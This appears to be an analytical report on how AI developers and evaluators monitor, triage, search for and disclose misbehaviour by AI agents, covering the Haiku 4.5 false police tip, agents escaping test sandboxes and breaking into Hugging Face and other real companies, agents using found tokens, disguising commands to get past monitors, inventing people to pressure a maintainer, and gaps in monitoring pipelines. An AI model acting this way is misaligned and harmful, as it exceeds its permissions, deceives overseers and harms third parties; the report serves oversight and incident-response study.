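In the earlier example, an agent used an administrator's key to delete an archive folder while repairing a nightly backup. Before a researcher at Anthropic sees this case, software discards the common false alarms, summarises the session and selects it as one of the more worrying. The researcher then checks the transcript for the engineer's instructions, the command and the result. Unless the engineer had given the agent the key and told it to clear the archive, the agent misbehaved, and the researcher has to judge how badly. Losing a folder that someone can restore is a minor problem, but using an administrator's key without permission is a security problem even when nothing is lost.

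In April, Anthropic's process for following up on reports of strange behaviour was fairly informal. According to Anthropic, staff posted the reports on Slack, its internal messaging service, and weighed several factors when deciding how much effort to spend on them. A major problem such as reward hacking could get its own task force. Staff were less likely to investigate rarer failures that had no clear path to a serious incident. After investigating, they could reverse the damage, look for similar actions elsewhere, block the route the agent had taken and change the training that had led to the behaviour. Anthropic had not evaluated how well its investigations worked. It expected them to catch blatant misconduct, but thought they might miss subtler cases in which the evidence was ambiguous.

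An informal process works for a handful of cases a week. It also gives a misbehaving model less to tamper with, since researchers do much of the review by talking in person and could switch to another messaging service if they suspected interference. But the first example of a new problem often looks like a rare failure that has no clear way of leading to a serious incident, and Anthropic's staff were inclined to leave such cases alone.

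OpenAI grades its alerts by severity. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it reserves the highest level for rare and serious forms of misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model consistently pursues hidden aims. Moderate alerts go to members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation. In March OpenAI said it sends higher-severity cases for human review within 30 minutes. That is soon enough to interrupt an agent during a task that takes hours, but a ten-minute task could finish before the review.

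Reviewers can agree on what an agent did and still disagree about how serious it was. In one of OpenAI's cases, what seems to have been an automated script asked an agent for the time hundreds of times in a row. The agent eventually replied with instructions aimed at taking control of whoever was asking, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. One reader of the company's account disagreed, because the agent seemed to be trying to make the prompts stop. Another pointed out that deleting login keys was unlikely to stop them. The first reader's interpretation would make the incident more serious, because it would mean the agent attacked its user.

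### How many cases people can read

In spring 2026, Anthropic's researchers read about 50 transcripts a week that software had picked out as the most worrying. Because this number doesn't depend on how many serious cases there are, the researchers may read some trivial ones in a quiet week and leave some serious ones unread in a bad week.

A developer could instead read everything above a fixed level of severity, but then a bad week creates a backlog. Suppose an ordinary week produces 40 serious cases, the week after a new model arrives produces 90, and staff can read 50 a week. Under a quota, 40 of the 90 go unread. Under a fixed threshold, staff eventually read all 90, but each ordinary week leaves room for only ten old cases, so they need four more weeks to catch up, at a time when the developer knows least about its model.

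OpenAI appears to have had a similar workload. Over five months, its system monitored tens of millions of transcripts from internal coding agents, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, or roughly 46 a week. That is at most about 0.01% of the transcripts. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which OpenAI's own staff tried to provoke them, so the number of real cases was lower.

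Neither company's weekly number is much use for tracking trends. Anthropic could still be reading 50 transcripts a week next year even if its models were misbehaving twice as often or half as often, because the number depends on how much time researchers have. To follow a trend, a developer would have to count flags at an earlier stage and keep the detector and threshold the same throughout, which is hard to do when it keeps improving both.

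The software that chooses those 50 transcripts has had little testing. Anthropic mixed five transcripts in which staff had staged misconduct into one day's traffic, and the second-stage filter surfaced four of them. This is encouraging, but a filter with only a 50% chance of surfacing each such transcript would surface at least four of the five about 19% of the time. Anthropic did not run even this test on the filter for its completion-only monitor.

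### What routine monitoring has found

The most specific published rates are for Claude Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the model's system card, gives them as shares of completions. The right-hand column converts each limit into a number of cases.

| What Anthropic's offline monitoring found | Share of completions | Cases in ten million completions |
|---|---|---|
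| Getting around a restriction | Below 0.01% | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Raising permissions by way of a sub-agent | Below 0.01% | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Clear dishonesty | Below 0.0002% | Fewer than 20 |
| Moving data without authorisation | Below 0.0002% | Fewer than 20 |
| Sandbagging, overt malice or long-term strategic deception | None found | None found |

These rates look tiny partly because a completion is only one step in a session. If a session contains 200 completions, and one completion in 10,000 gets around a restriction, up to one session in 50 includes such an act. An engineer who starts ten sessions a day could come across one such session a week. The true rate may be well below the published limit, but it also includes any cases the monitors missed.

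Both companies stress that their models get around restrictions. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview would occasionally ignore the user's instructions and common sense to get past a technical obstacle, even where this could do damage. Monitoring, pre-release tests and complaints from staff all pointed to this behaviour. The model was usually open about what it was doing. All the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, which staff had already been using widely but which lacked some of the training that later proved most effective.

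In March, OpenAI described its agents as overly eager to work around restrictions, especially when a user's request inadvertently encouraged it. Some had called copies of themselves to do what they were not allowed to do, and some had disguised commands to get past monitors. The disguised commands deserve more concern than their frequency suggests, because an agent that disguises a command to finish a task could do the same for something worse.

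OpenAI's monitor also caught agents trying to upload files to the public internet. Anthropic's published limit for unauthorised data transfers is 50 times lower than its limit for getting around restrictions. The danger is not necessarily 50 times smaller, because nobody can recall a confidential file once strangers have copied it, whereas an engineer can restore a changed setting.

The table has no separate row for misuse of credentials. Most cases probably fall under the first row, since a key or password that an agent finds is an obvious way around a restriction. A separate count would be useful because developers can address this problem directly by keeping keys out of the files that agents read.

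Monitoring is most helpful for catching dishonesty, which people are less likely to notice on their own. An engineer who reads that the tests passed has little reason to run them again. Anthropic's pipeline found several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

Measured rates of dishonesty depend heavily on how it is defined. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have completed work in about 259 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies. Although that is more than a thousand times Anthropic's limit for Mythos Preview, the two figures are barely comparable, because the ChatGPT figure counts all such false claims, while Anthropic's covers clear dishonesty, mainly about how the model got past an obstacle. Most completions in a coding session also make no claim about finished work. Anthropic lists overstated research results among the mistakes its staff know to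 expect from Mythos Preview, along with errors that make a safety method look less promising than it is. Such familiar mistakes presumably occur more than twice in a million completions, so most of them must fall outside the count of clear dishonesty.

The summary of the system card gives test results for destructive mistakes but no rate from monitoring. When researchers wrote the beginning of the model's response, Mythos Preview went on to behave destructively in 18–25% of coding tests, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. These tests deliberately push a model towards damage, so they are useful for comparing models but don't measure how often an agent will delete the wrong thing in ordinary use.

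### No sabotage, scheming or sandbagging

OpenAI said in March that it had not yet detected any real case of scheming, sabotage (deliberately damaging the work) or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) among its internal coding agents. No real conversation had reached the highest level of severity in the five months of monitoring. Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview were similar.

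OpenAI also said it had seen no evidence of motivations beyond the original task. A reader objected that this claim did not fit the company's own examples, such as the agent that tried to manipulate the script asking for the time. The reader suggested a narrower claim, that the models do not seem to have goals for what happens in the world long after a session ends. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitoring agreed that this was the intended point and that the company could have phrased it better. The narrower claim is easier to defend and still matters because a model without such long-term goals has no reason to wait months for an opportunity.

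The finding is weaker for sandbagging than for other misconduct. Anthropic predicted in April that offline monitoring would expose serious misconduct, but it excluded sandbagging from that prediction. If an agent deliberately does worse research than it could, its transcript can still look like ordinary work. If a monitor would probably miss sandbagging, the absence of flags for it is little evidence that none occurred.

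OpenAI defends its monitor by noting that it flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. Another reader called this a weak test, because people report what they happen to see, and a capable model trying to avoid detection would hide from them first. The researcher answered that a model would have to devise such an attack, and that current models would probably reveal the planning in their reasoning. He added that testing the monitor against deliberate attacks was a high priority. His defence is reasonable as long as models' reasoning stays readable.

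More serious behaviour by OpenAI's agents has since become public. In September OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in its models, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that worked together to break into websites, some run by the Australian government, in search of information.

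These break-ins do not clearly contradict the March statement, which concerned internal coding. An agent that attacks a database to find a fact may also be pursuing only its task. But it would have been too optimistic to take the statement to mean that OpenAI's agents were doing no serious harm, because an agent can do such harm without any hidden aim.

### Anthropic's October report on unintended actions

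On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published the fullest account so far of what its models had done to other people's websites during tests and internal work. It sorted the cases into four categories.

The first is exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which could not reach a university-hosted tool it needed for a scientific analysis. The model found an insecure script on the university's server, used it to read the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and exploited it to run commands on the server.

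Another category is reaching data behind an access token or a fee. A token is a string of characters that works like a password for software. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 looked through the configuration of a local government's online property map, found tokens that still worked, and used them to query the map's server directly. In a statistics project for an Anthropic researcher, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to search a database without paying the agency's fee. The tokens in both cases were more or less public, which may explain why the model used them, but that did not give it permission to do so.

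Claude also used URL shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. The remaining category, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, includes the false police tip and a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first.

Сизов reports that Anthropic found these problems in a review of its models' activity that began in July. The company found them in old records, which Сизов takes as a sign that it knew too little about what its software was doing at the time. That criticism seems fair for the evaluations, since Anthropic had said in April that its offline monitors did not read most of them.

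Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the agencies publicly, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. To its knowledge, none of the cases involved customers' data. It considered the cases much less severe than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it had disclosed in July and September.

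That ranking is reasonable as a judgement of the damage. But the October cases are more worrying in another way, because nobody had asked the models to attack anything. A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), emphasises that the detailed examples came from web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection. Any business that gives an agent web access sets it tasks like these.

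Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. It thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of these cases, but it does not consider better instructions a full solution because people set ambiguous tasks every day. It also does not think alignment training is enough on its own, at least in the short term.

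Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some public evaluations offline, stopped running others, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It also built tools that blocked all the described cases when it tested them. Developers should run this check, but Anthropic knew the cases when it built the tools, so the result is weak evidence that the tools would block an unfamiliar one.

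### The false police tip

The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had set it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips from the public about unsolved killings. It filled in the tip form on a page about one of them. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 that night.

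Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune, the BBC and TechCrunch report that the company notified the police on 7 October, but according to a note on Anthropic's own report, it shared the finding on 8 October, after completing its technical review. TechCrunch reports that Anthropic gave notice on the 7th and met the police the next day, which may explain the difference. The police had not known about the tip. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

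The Philadelphia Police Department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". It saw no sign that anyone had breached its systems, but said it was no less serious that an AI system had presented invented information as though it came from a person who knew about a homicide. Fortune also quotes the department as saying that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

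Most of the delay was in detection. Of the 81 days between the tip and the first notice to the police, Anthropic was unaware of the tip for 72 and spent nine reviewing it. Those nine days are also open to criticism, because a short warning need not wait for a technical review. But even if Anthropic had told the police within an hour of discovering the tip, it would have done so more than two months after the tip was sent.

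A monitor might have missed the tip even if it had read the transcript at the time. Anthropic's monitors compare an agent's actions with what its instructions allowed, and these instructions allowed the agent to fill in forms. To catch the problem, a monitor would have had to distinguish a homicide tip line from a newsletter sign-up and recognise that an invented sighting could send detectives to the wrong person.

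Persistence does not explain this case well, because nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic suggests that Claude was only producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it says its view may change. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the tip is strong evidence that the model had lost track of the difference between an exercise and the real world, but little evidence of bad intentions.

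The false tip would rank near the bottom of a severity scale with scheming at the top, but a homicide detective would rank it much higher. A developer could avoid this mismatch by scoring each case twice, once for what it suggests about the model and once for its effect on other people. Anthropic's description of the real-world impact as minimal is accurate here only because the tip was marked as spam.

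The public knows about the tip because Anthropic chose to look for such cases and publish them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, called the voluntary disclosure encouraging but said it showed the need for independent verification. Google's record supports that view. Bot Mutiny relays a report that Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. A developer may therefore have few published incidents because it discloses fewer of them.

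### Flags that nobody read

A review process can lose a case that the detector caught. Anthropic's monitor flagged both of Mythos Preview's mass deletions of computing jobs, but the second-stage filter dropped the flags, so the company must have learned of the deletions in some other way.

Anthropic says the filter probably missed the inadvertent deletions because it focused on the dangers in the company's risk assessment, such as sabotage of safety research or a model copying itself to outside computers. That assessment explicitly excludes honest mistakes, so missing the deletions was somewhat consistent with the filter's design, but Anthropic would like its pipeline to flag them.

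The deletion that Anthropic described in August was a different failure, because it was unmonitored and so never flagged. Wider monitoring could have caught it, but would not have helped with these two cases, which the monitor had already processed.

A filter that ignores accidents also makes sabotage harder to find. A reviewer who sees a mass deletion must first work out whether it was accidental, but the filter made that judgement before any person had looked. A model that wanted to do damage could hide it by choosing a kind of harm that the filter treats as a mistake. Anthropic could send large deletions to a separate queue, read by the people who run the affected systems. They would quickly notice a missing set of jobs, and the control researchers would keep their 50 places a week for other cases.

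Review can also miss what an agent leaves undone. In one case, agents refused part of a task and nobody noticed for three days. A detector that looks for harmful actions won't flag a refusal, because a refusal involves no suspicious command or upload. A detector built to catch misuse may even classify the refusal as good behaviour.

The person who set the task may not see the refusal either. If a main agent divides a job among twenty sub-agents and one declines its share, the refusal is recorded in that sub-agent's transcript, but the user reads only the main agent's summary. To catch this, a monitor has to compare what the user asked for with what the agents finished. The agent software could do much of that without a language model, by recording each delegated task and alerting the user when one ends without a result.

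## Searching past records after an incident

Monitors miss some misbehaviour, and reviewers sometimes set aside flags they should have followed up. When a developer learns of such a case, perhaps from a victim or from another company's announcement, it can search its stored transcripts for similar cases. Several organisations did this in the summer of 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' computers during tests.

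All these break-ins happened in cybersecurity evaluations, the kind developers run before a release to find out how well a model can hack. The evaluators had told the models to attack something and ran them without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often an agent will attack strangers in ordinary use, but they are more useful as evidence about monitoring, because the evaluators had stored transcripts of the break-ins and in most cases took weeks or months to recognise what had happened.

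### How a search works

Investigators first choose a pattern that software can search for, such as a public internet address in a transcript, because a simple program cannot determine whether a model broke into a real company. A model in a sealed test environment should not contact any public address, but its transcript may contain many harmless mentions of them, for example in a program's documentation.

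The program then scans every transcript for the pattern. This first scan should be broad, because a harmless hit only adds some reading, while nobody will look again at a transcript the scan doesn't flag. Next, a language model reads the hits and judges what happened in each. In Anthropic's largest search, the first scan reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, a little under 2%. If the transcripts were of similar length, having a model read all of them would have cost about 52 times as much.

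Finally, people check the cases that the model flags. They often need someone else's records, because a transcript can show that an agent logged in to a server but not whether the server was part of the exercise. The server's owner can usually confirm that quickly.

Safety filters can stop a model from reading the search hits. When Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, investigated an attack on its systems in July, it had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first sent this material to leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked it because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. A developer can switch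 off its own models' filters for a search, but a victim using another company's model may not be able to, so Hugging Face recommends having a suitable model ready beforehand.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach first

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out, but not whose model the agents ran on. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and had been taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. The agents escaped their closed test environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them.

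OpenAI's later technical report gives a clearer order of events than that announcement, which said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. That wording could suggest that the two companies noticed the activity at about the same time. According to the report, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, after learning of Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

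On 19 July, a security tool detected unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI did not connect this activity to Hugging Face at first. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

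Hugging Face therefore noticed the breach first. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the breach to connect it to its own agents, and needed Hugging Face's records to be confident of this. OpenAI was also somewhat lucky, because the actions that set off the alarm on 19 July targeted its own infrastructure and played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that day, Hugging Face might have had to trace the attack back to OpenAI by itself.

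OpenAI had received earlier warnings about its own network. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software packages, and saw some reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use made the package server unavailable, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it.

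OpenAI took that server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weak points it had found. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness.

The detectors had worked in June and July, and people had investigated their alerts. But the responders seem to have treated the problem mainly as a faulty server to repair, when it was also evidence of what the agents would try next. The mistake is understandable, since an agent in a hacking test is supposed to probe networks. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time how significant the agents' messages were, and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. If a rule had ended any run in which an agent acted outside the exercise, the staff on call would not have had to judge how much the probing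 mattered.

After 20 July, OpenAI searched millions of training and evaluation records, including the models' chains of thought. It traced the first attempt to reach the internet through the package server to 8 May, when an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that required files it could not open. OpenAI also found that its agents had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts at four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations.

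OpenAI says that hindsight improved the recall of these reviews for the kinds of behaviour in the incident. The main advantage of searching after an incident is that investigators know what to look for. But because they search for specific kinds of behaviour, finding none gives little assurance about other kinds.

OpenAI needed time even to find every copy of the model. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but six days later it had to shut down another version, which had been receiving little traffic.

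### Anthropic's first search

Anthropic began its own review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. To find out whether any Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed, it searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which that seemed possible. On the first day, Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude might have done so, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents across six runs.

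All three took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that makes cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. In each, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions wrongly said that the model had no internet access.

Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In four runs it broke into that company's systems, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious PyPI package that led Anthropic to test its offline monitor. Fifteen systems ran the package before PyPI removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when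 it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Nobody had noticed it for about three months or more, and the search found it in two days. Anyone reading the transcripts could have seen some of the evidence at any time, because Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in all four of its runs that the system it was attacking was real.

Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so there would also have been time to intervene. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who found it encouraging that Anthropic had searched its records and disclosed the results quickly, but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Anthropic accepts that such monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

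Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The chance that Claude attacks a stranger when it can is presumably much higher, because the total includes every run in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible. In many of those runs, the model may have had no open route to the internet, or no reason to look for one because it could reach its intended target. The rate among runs with an open connection and an unreachable target would be much more informative.

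Irregular's work for OpenAI had a similar fault. On 4 August, OpenAI said that Irregular had found a case in which OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). As in the Opus 4.7 incident, the website had the same name as the fictional company in the test. Developers that use the same evaluator can have the same faults in their tests, so when one discovers a break-in, the others have good reason to search the records of their own tests with that evaluator.

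### The transcripts that the first search missed

To disclose its first results quickly, Anthropic had relied on an agentic search, in which a model looks for the relevant records. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR for an independent investigation, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

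The oldest incident therefore came to light last, and only because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to someone else. This is a practical argument for outside review, which can help even before the reviewer reads anything. Preparing records for an outside investigator requires staff to find out what exists, while in planning an internal search they tend to look where they think trouble is likely.

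Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and sub-agent logs. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the hits. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as severe.

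Finding the known incidents again is a modest test of the search. If the search catches each severe incident with probability *r*, independently of the others, it will catch all four with probability *r*⁴, which is 6% when *r* is 0.5 and 41% when *r* is 0.8. So the result is evidence against a very poor search, but it is compatible with one that misses a fifth of severe incidents. Anthropic also knew about the four cases when it designed the search, which probably made them easier to find than unfamiliar ones.

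Even if the search had a one-in-five chance of missing any given incident, the chance that it missed all of three further incidents would be 0.2³, or less than 1%, assuming each miss was independent. The search is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's models did not commit many similar break-ins in the activity it covered.

The result is much weaker evidence about other kinds of harm. An agent that damaged something inside Anthropic's own network might leave no public address in its transcript, in which case the first scan would miss it. Anthropic's conclusion also covers only severe cases. Anthropic judged the actions on real websites that it reported in October, including the false police tip, to be less severe, so they don't contradict the result.

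### When the evaluator holds the transcripts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, so it had its own records to search. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

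In the most serious run, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Unlike the environments in Anthropic's four incidents, this one had internet access on purpose, because AISI wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

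For this incident, AISI's *Incident Report* reports unsanctioned action by an agent in 10 of 122 runs, while Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in 9 of 43. Both counts are correct, because Anthropic's covers only the runs with its own model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
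| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs in AISI's evaluation, thousands of times the rate in Anthropic's first search. Much of the difference probably comes from the conditions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, the task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the intended limits. AISI adds that the faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even with correct ones.

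The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Nine bad runs out of 43 are therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency than they would be if the runs had been independent.

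AISI could act so quickly because it controlled the machines the agents worked on. Its staff could go straight from the network alarm to the transcript, and they knew what the exercise allowed. But the alarm was part of the institute's general security, and the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI says monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now introducing such monitoring.

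AISI also began looking for similar cases in its older tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts, containing close to four million messages. That is far fewer than Anthropic's 481 million, but the totals are a poor guide to how thorough each search was, because AISI was searching an evaluator's test records, while most of Anthropic's transcripts may have come from training and other work in which the models could not reach the internet.

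On 23 October, AISI (2026) and Anthropic each published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. When an evaluator shares its transcripts with the developer, both can investigate the same events, and outsiders can compare their interpretations.

### How long discovery took

The table gives the time from the event to its discovery. The delays for Anthropic's incidents are approximate because the company has given only the month of the earliest events.

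| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | Delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face's own detection system; then an alarm at OpenAI and a comparison of records | At most five days for Hugging Face; nine for OpenAI |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | April or later | Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs, on 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
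| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic's preparation of transcripts for METR, in August | Six to eight months |
| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's test | 25–28 July | AISI's network alarm, on 28 July | Up to three days |

The delays were short when security systems watched computers and networks continuously, and long when detection depended on someone searching transcripts for the right thing. Network alarms are not better monitors in general, though, because they can only respond to traffic that looks unusual. The agents in Irregular's environments were using a connection that neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew was open.

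Developers can't count on victims to notice, either. Hugging Face has a security team and uses language models to sort through its alerts. Anthropic's first disclosure covered three organisations. The two that Anthropic had reached by then had not detected the break-ins.

A long delay in discovering an incident harms the victim, because a company won't know to replace a password until it learns that a model has taken it. The delay also lets the same fault cause more incidents. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in environments from the same partner, and in each case a misconfiguration had left internet access open. If someone had read the January transcript soon after the run, Anthropic and Irregular might well have checked the other environments before April.

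### Telling the people affected

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted fairly quickly once they knew what had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection the day OpenAI discovered it, and went public the next day. Anthropic took three days to notify Irregular and the three affected organisations, and published its account three days later. AISI contacted GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, before publishing its report on 4 August, a week after the alarm. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had dealt with.

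Publishing quickly makes errors more likely. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, largely because the models had written that their surroundings were simulated. By September it thought it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and said that wanting to disclose promptly had limited its first analysis. The September account also needed corrections. It originally said that the research model had broken into several neighbouring systems, but the model had tried several and entered only one.

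These revisions are not a good reason to delay notifying affected companies. A company needs to know which of its systems an agent entered and which credentials to replace, and neither depends on why the agent did it. A developer can send that information at once and publish its explanation later. Hugging Face did something similar when it disclosed the attack before it had finished assessing whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

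Outsiders can check only part of what the developers have reported. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident but withheld the others to protect the organisations involved. Its agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. OpenAI has worked with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, on a similar assessment, and AISI also intends to bring in METR. These reviews are far better than no outside review, but they rely heavily on two organisations.

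### What a reporting deadline can do

New laws limit how long a developer may take to report a serious incident to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, a provider should send a first report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

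These periods start when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long it can go undetected. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July. If all three had been reportable, California's limit would have expired on 8 August and a 72-hour limit on 27 July, the day Anthropic notified the affected organisations. Neither limit would have applied to the time before 24 July, when the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months.

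A reporting deadline can still help uncover an undetected event at a different company. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and it found three incidents within two days. OpenAI published promptly without a deadline, but a less forthcoming company might have said nothing, and Anthropic would then not have had that reason to search. A report to a government would have the same effect only if other developers learned at least the outline of it.

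It can also be hard to say when a developer has learned of an incident. OpenAI's staff investigated agents' probing of the research network on 27 June and found evidence of an administrator-level compromise on 5 July, but they did not learn until 20 July that the company's own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator would probably accept 20 July as the date OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack, since the attack had not yet happened on the two earlier dates. But if the reporting deadline is counted only from when staff recognise how serious an incident is, a company that dismisses its alerts gets more time than one that investigates them properly.

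For the same reason, a deadline gives a developer a slight incentive not to search its old transcripts. If it never searches them, it will have fewer incidents to report. The risk is that a victim may trace the attack first, as Hugging Face might have done, and the company would then have to explain both the break-in and why it hadn't known about it. That risk is small when the victim would never have noticed the attack.

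California's law mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Stolen credentials and a few hundred rows of data would probably not qualify. The European code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits these events better, but the AI Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, so whether it covers a pre-release evaluation is debatable.

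A rule meant to help developers discover incidents would have to apply before anyone knows of one. Regulators could ask developers to keep transcripts of high-risk evaluations, search them within a fixed time after each run, and report both when each incident happened and when they found it. Anthropic's report of its January incident would then have shown a delay of six to eight months, even if the company had filed it within a day of finding the incident.

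## Finding the cause of unusual behaviour

A developer that knows what an agent did still has to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. An agent may have deleted a folder because the folder was mislabelled, which calls for correcting the label, or because the model deletes whatever is in its way, which calls for retraining.

### Six explanations for a deleted folder

In the earlier example, an agent deleted an archive folder while repairing a nightly backup. The deletion has at least six possible explanations, and an investigator needs different records to test each.

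| Explanation | What might have happened | Records that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The model's dispositions | The model tends to remove obstacles without asking | Reruns of the session and of similar tasks, on this model and on others |
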